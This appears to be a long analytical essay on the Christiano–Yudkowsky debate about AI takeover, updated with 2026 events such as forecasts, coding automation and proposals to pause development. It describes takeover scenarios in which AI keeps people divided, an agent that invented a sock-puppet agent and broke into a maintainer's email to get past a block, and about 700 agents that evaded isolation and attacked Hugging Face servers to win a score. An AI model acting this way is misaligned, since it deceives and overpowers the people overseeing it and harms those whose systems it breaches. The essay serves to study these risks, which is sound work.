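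In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover over that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if companies go at full speed without precautions. The takeover estimate allows for some slowing and the one-third doesn't, so dividing the first by the second won't give the chance that a superintelligence would take over.

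In September Christiano had put the one-year risk at 4%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's view changed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes a higher figure, "maybe 20 percent", but that covers any AI misalignment that stops people from living normally within a year, including collateral damage. All of these figures are personal judgments, and Christiano said the September numbers did not come from a model.

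The 2019 essay allowed for a scenario like this, noting that fast enough progress would move the same problems inside a laboratory. Part I then hardly happens, because society has no time to hand its institutions over to AI. It is also easier to explain why the systems act together, since they are copies of one company's agents and share any fault in their training. But it is harder to explain how they win, because the agents in the 2026 scenario start with one company's computers, whereas the systems in the 2019 essay were already running the police and the army when they turned.

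In Christiano's account, the cause of the takeover hasn't changed. Training still rewards AI for behavior that a system with the wrong goals would also produce, and many systems still act together once they can win. They start by taking over existing computers, so the takeover doesn't depend on anything like a nanofactory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that, except for the timing, the account was remarkably close to what Christiano might have outlined in 2016.

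Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing "hard power", meaning military force, is much harder than stories like this suggest. He takes the year's hacking incidents seriously but doubts they are a first step toward rogue AI overthrowing governments. He quotes a version of the story by Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debates, in which governments and militaries may by then fully depend on the AI systems. That dependence would solve the problem of getting military force, but it requires the wide use of AI that the 2019 essay assumed, and armed forces would need time to become that dependent. Otherwise, the agents have to get military force some other way or keep the government from using its own.

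Christiano suggested part of an answer in the Hinton Lectures, public talks he gave in Toronto that month. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. An AI that could keep people divided for long enough might not have to defeat an army.

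He gave a real case of an AI putting pressure on a person. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email. So an AI agent has already invented an ally to get past a person. But this agent was trying to finish a task that people had set, and it had to mislead only one maintainer, which is far easier than dividing a country while its government tries to shut the AI down.

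## Where they part, and what follows for strategy

After the 2021 debate, one reader wondered whether the disagreement mattered, since Yudkowsky and Christiano seemed to agree that alignment was hard and to differ only about what the world looks like shortly before the end. The reader wrote that someone who knew which of them was right could make a lot of money on AI companies, but that Christiano would probably do the same research either way.

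Another reader replied that the answer affects what humanity should do. If Yudkowsky is right, people have to foresee most of the problems, because they'll have little time to study AI that is advanced enough to learn from but too weak to be dangerous. A single small group might also build powerful AI before anyone else, so the quality and secrecy of individual organizations matter more and governments matter less. If Christiano is right, people can learn much more by trial and error, and visible failures will bring more researchers to the problem. Christiano hadn't endorsed this summary, though much of what he wrote in 2022 fits it.

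### Which dangerous AI comes first?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that AI able to build nanotechnology will come too late to be the first great danger, because weaker systems will already have killed people or transformed research. His reasoning, which he gave in the 2021 debate, is that if an AI could improve itself to world-ending power in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have ended the world first.

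He thought progress would speed up. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research after 12 months, then again after 6 and again after 3. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, the first five would take a little over 23 months and the next five about three weeks. Shortages of chips or electricity would eventually stop the doublings, but progress without any jumps can still leave people almost no time at the end.

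Yudkowsky accepted that there is always an earlier system that is nearly as good, but denied that it has nearly as much effect. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of human impact on the world. He also pointed to the first nuclear reactor, which was just short of critical an hour before it worked. A nuclear reaction grows or shrinks depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Over 10,000 generations, an average of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its size, while an average of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times larger. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold.

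Yudkowsky gave two more reasons to expect a sharp change. First, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, for fear of discovery, while one that could hide everything would act. Second, regulation keeps weaker AI from changing the economy much. Designing a vaccine in a day achieves little if getting permission to sell it takes years, so he expected ordinary economic growth until some AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

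AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a jump. He remembered expert forecasters giving it a 20% chance against Lee, but a reader found that one forecasting site had given it a 65% chance the day before the match. Christiano estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed the jump to money, since a large laboratory had moved into a field where individual programmers used to work. He expected fewer such surprises in AI generally, because companies would be spending enormous sums on it.

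Christiano also objects to the idea that an AI would hide its abilities while it waits. He argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. Before anyone had an AI that could design nanotechnology, they would have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument about abilities that developers reward, but it is weaker for those they don't, such as evading the developers themselves. It also doesn't cover intentions. Christiano accepts that an AI could do its best work on every task and still be waiting for a chance to take over.

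Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet that would settle their disagreements, because both expected the next few years to follow existing trends. They came closest to finding one on programming. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out bad, improve gradually, and speed up coding a great deal well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano also expected AI to automate AI research gradually. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of that research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world.

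On these points, events have mostly matched Christiano's view. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new estimates of their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Progress has been extremely fast, but AI hasn't jumped from useless to superhuman.

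The laboratories give different accounts of how much AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, though in late November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are evidence against the idea that AI would contribute little to research until it was about to end the world, but they don't show whether a feedback loop has started.

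None of this refutes Yudkowsky's claim about thresholds, because a reactor's neutron multiplication factor also rises smoothly until it passes 1. Yudkowsky may also turn out to be closer to the truth about the economy. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense begins with world output doubling in four years, and output is growing far more slowly than that. If superintelligence arrived within a year, as Christiano now thinks possible, it would probably come before any such doubling. Christiano allowed in 2021 that a fast takeoff might happen while AI companies were only about 1% of the economy.

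### One pivotal act, or many smaller measures

If an AI that can kill everyone might appear with little warning, and competitors will soon have one too, then even a developer with a safe AI has to quickly stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for one large action, done with an aligned AI, that achieves this. His usual example in *AGI Ruin* is burning all GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and only uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. A weak AI may be safe, he argues, but building one doesn't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. He thinks no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

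Christiano considers the idea misguided. He thinks aligned AI could lower the risk in several ways, none of them decisive. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If five such measures each removed a fifth of the remaining risk, together they would remove about two thirds of the original risk.

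Christiano also objects on political grounds. He argues that a company powerful enough to shut down the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret and how forcefully governments would respond. He thinks a government policy to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that its chances are still much better than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival.

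The political objection is strong whichever AI comes first, since a plan that gives states a reason to attack a laboratory is dangerous even if the AI works perfectly. Christiano's alternative depends more on the order, because it needs weaker AI to exist long enough to do useful safety work. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He also thinks people can check an AI's ideas much more easily than they could come up with them. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify an AI's alignment proposals at all.

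Christiano was less comfortable about this by November 2026. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. If the explosion lasts only months, people will have to decide in that time whether the solution is right, with help from systems they don't yet know how to trust.

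### Learning before the critical try

Both men accept that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but Christiano says Yudkowsky wrongly treats this as meaning that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky does say that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but he doubts that it will cover the problems that kill them.

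Yudkowsky's reason is that some problems may only appear once an AI is very capable. An AI can't pretend to be aligned until it understands its developers well enough to fool them. Yudkowsky argues that if this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence appear after it. An AI might not be tempted to kill and replace its programmers until it could do so. Researchers could try to produce such problems early, in a laboratory. But they would have to predict all the important ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system.

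Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can then study those too. He also doubts that AI will have to make a single leap from safe to dangerous conditions, because developers keep training it as its abilities grow. He thinks the lack of an event that forces people to act makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science, because people could run the right experiments but may not bother.

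In July 2026, Yudkowsky and Christiano got an unplanned experiment when agents at OpenAI that were trying to score well on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident, drawing on six days the investigators spent on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt's short summary with the same title (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together, sending more than 70,000 messages according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers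 and took full control of one.

Cotra wrote afterward in a personal capacity that the incident was far more severe than she expected. Some agents had risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. She felt that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought agents could probably set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. This is her judgment about the trend, and a hidden operation is still a long way from control of a country.

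The incident fits Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's. Many agents, none of them superintelligent, acted together without anyone planning it. They did so in pursuit of a score, a motive Christiano had been warning about since 2023. People also found out and could investigate, so a serious failure came before any fatal one. But Cotra had already seen OpenAI's first public account when she started investigating, and she still had the scale and the agents' goals wrong. So how much people learn from a failure depends on whether the company lets outsiders investigate.

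Yudkowsky's side can point out that these agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. Cotra thought they could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on fooling people. She wasn't sure there would be another warning shot this clear (a visible, survivable failure that shows a larger danger), because future agents could hide better and companies could play down what they find.

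Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a more moderate view of AI risk in general. They call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it may automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense. Applied to the Hugging Face attack, their approach would mean putting more effort into protecting the companies that agents might attack. That would also be useful in the scenario Christiano describes, where each measure lowers the risk a little, but it would do much less against the superintelligence Yudkowsky describes.

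A failure can also teach the AI the wrong lesson. Christiano warned in 2023 that if companies punish only small offenses, an AI may learn to attempt only large ones. Stopping the visible misbehavior could then remove the warning signs without removing the motive. After OpenAI first disclosed the attack, METR proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder reported that this would include investigating the "motives" behind them. If Christiano is right, companies should do this before any retraining, while the AI still shows the behavior.

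### Can anyone slow development down?

Platformer reported that Cotra's post helped renew discussion of whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had much hope of that in 2022. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argued that if the most powerful companies and governments all held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

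MIRI now campaigns for roughly that exception. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that countries first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities everywhere. They could then impose a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI, lasting until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky's side still holds his 2022 view that voluntary restraint by a few companies would fail, and has concluded that governments should attempt the much harder thing he said would be necessary.

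Christiano moved toward a pause by a different route. In 2023 he promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to safety conditions for building more powerful AI. Some supporters of a moratorium complained that these policies gave companies an excuse to keep developing it. In September 2026, Christiano wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, but that developers could do a lot to reduce it on their own, including slowing down when necessary.

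By November he wanted companies to immediately stop improving their methods for pre-training and reinforcement learning, the two main stages of training, while their security was so weak, Constantin reports. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If a company later wanted to slow down for safety, a rival, likely China according to Patel, could steal its models or methods and race ahead.

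Christiano's pause would last for months at least, and possibly for six to 12, because he thinks fixing security would take that long. MIRI's halt has no planned length. It would stop all development and deployment of frontier AI, which is far broader than Christiano's proposal about better algorithms. Companies could begin Christiano's pause themselves, but MIRI's halt needs governments that can detect and stop violations anywhere in the world.

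The conditions for resuming differ even more. A company could secure its models and research secrets while having no idea how to align a superintelligence. Under the security condition alone, it could then go back to improving its algorithms, which MIRI would not accept. Christiano answers that security makes later pauses possible, because a company that can keep its secrets is in a position to stop when its AI starts to misbehave. Mowshowitz describes the proposal more broadly, as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. That pause would be closer to the one MIRI proposes, and could last much longer than a year.

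Both proposals respond to the spread of knowledge about how to build powerful AI. If Yudkowsky was right in 2022 that several others would be only two years behind the leader, a leader that paused alone for a year would use up half its lead. Christiano's pause would stop the leaders from producing new methods for others to steal, but it wouldn't stop rivals from using methods that have already leaked or discovering their own. To prevent that, a pause limited to a few companies needs to be backed by something like MIRI's international enforcement.

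Christiano admits that few people share his view, and he offered it as a private citizen, not on behalf of OpenAI's board. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but that doesn't mean he expects it to happen. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that Christiano expects progress to speed up because of AI itself.
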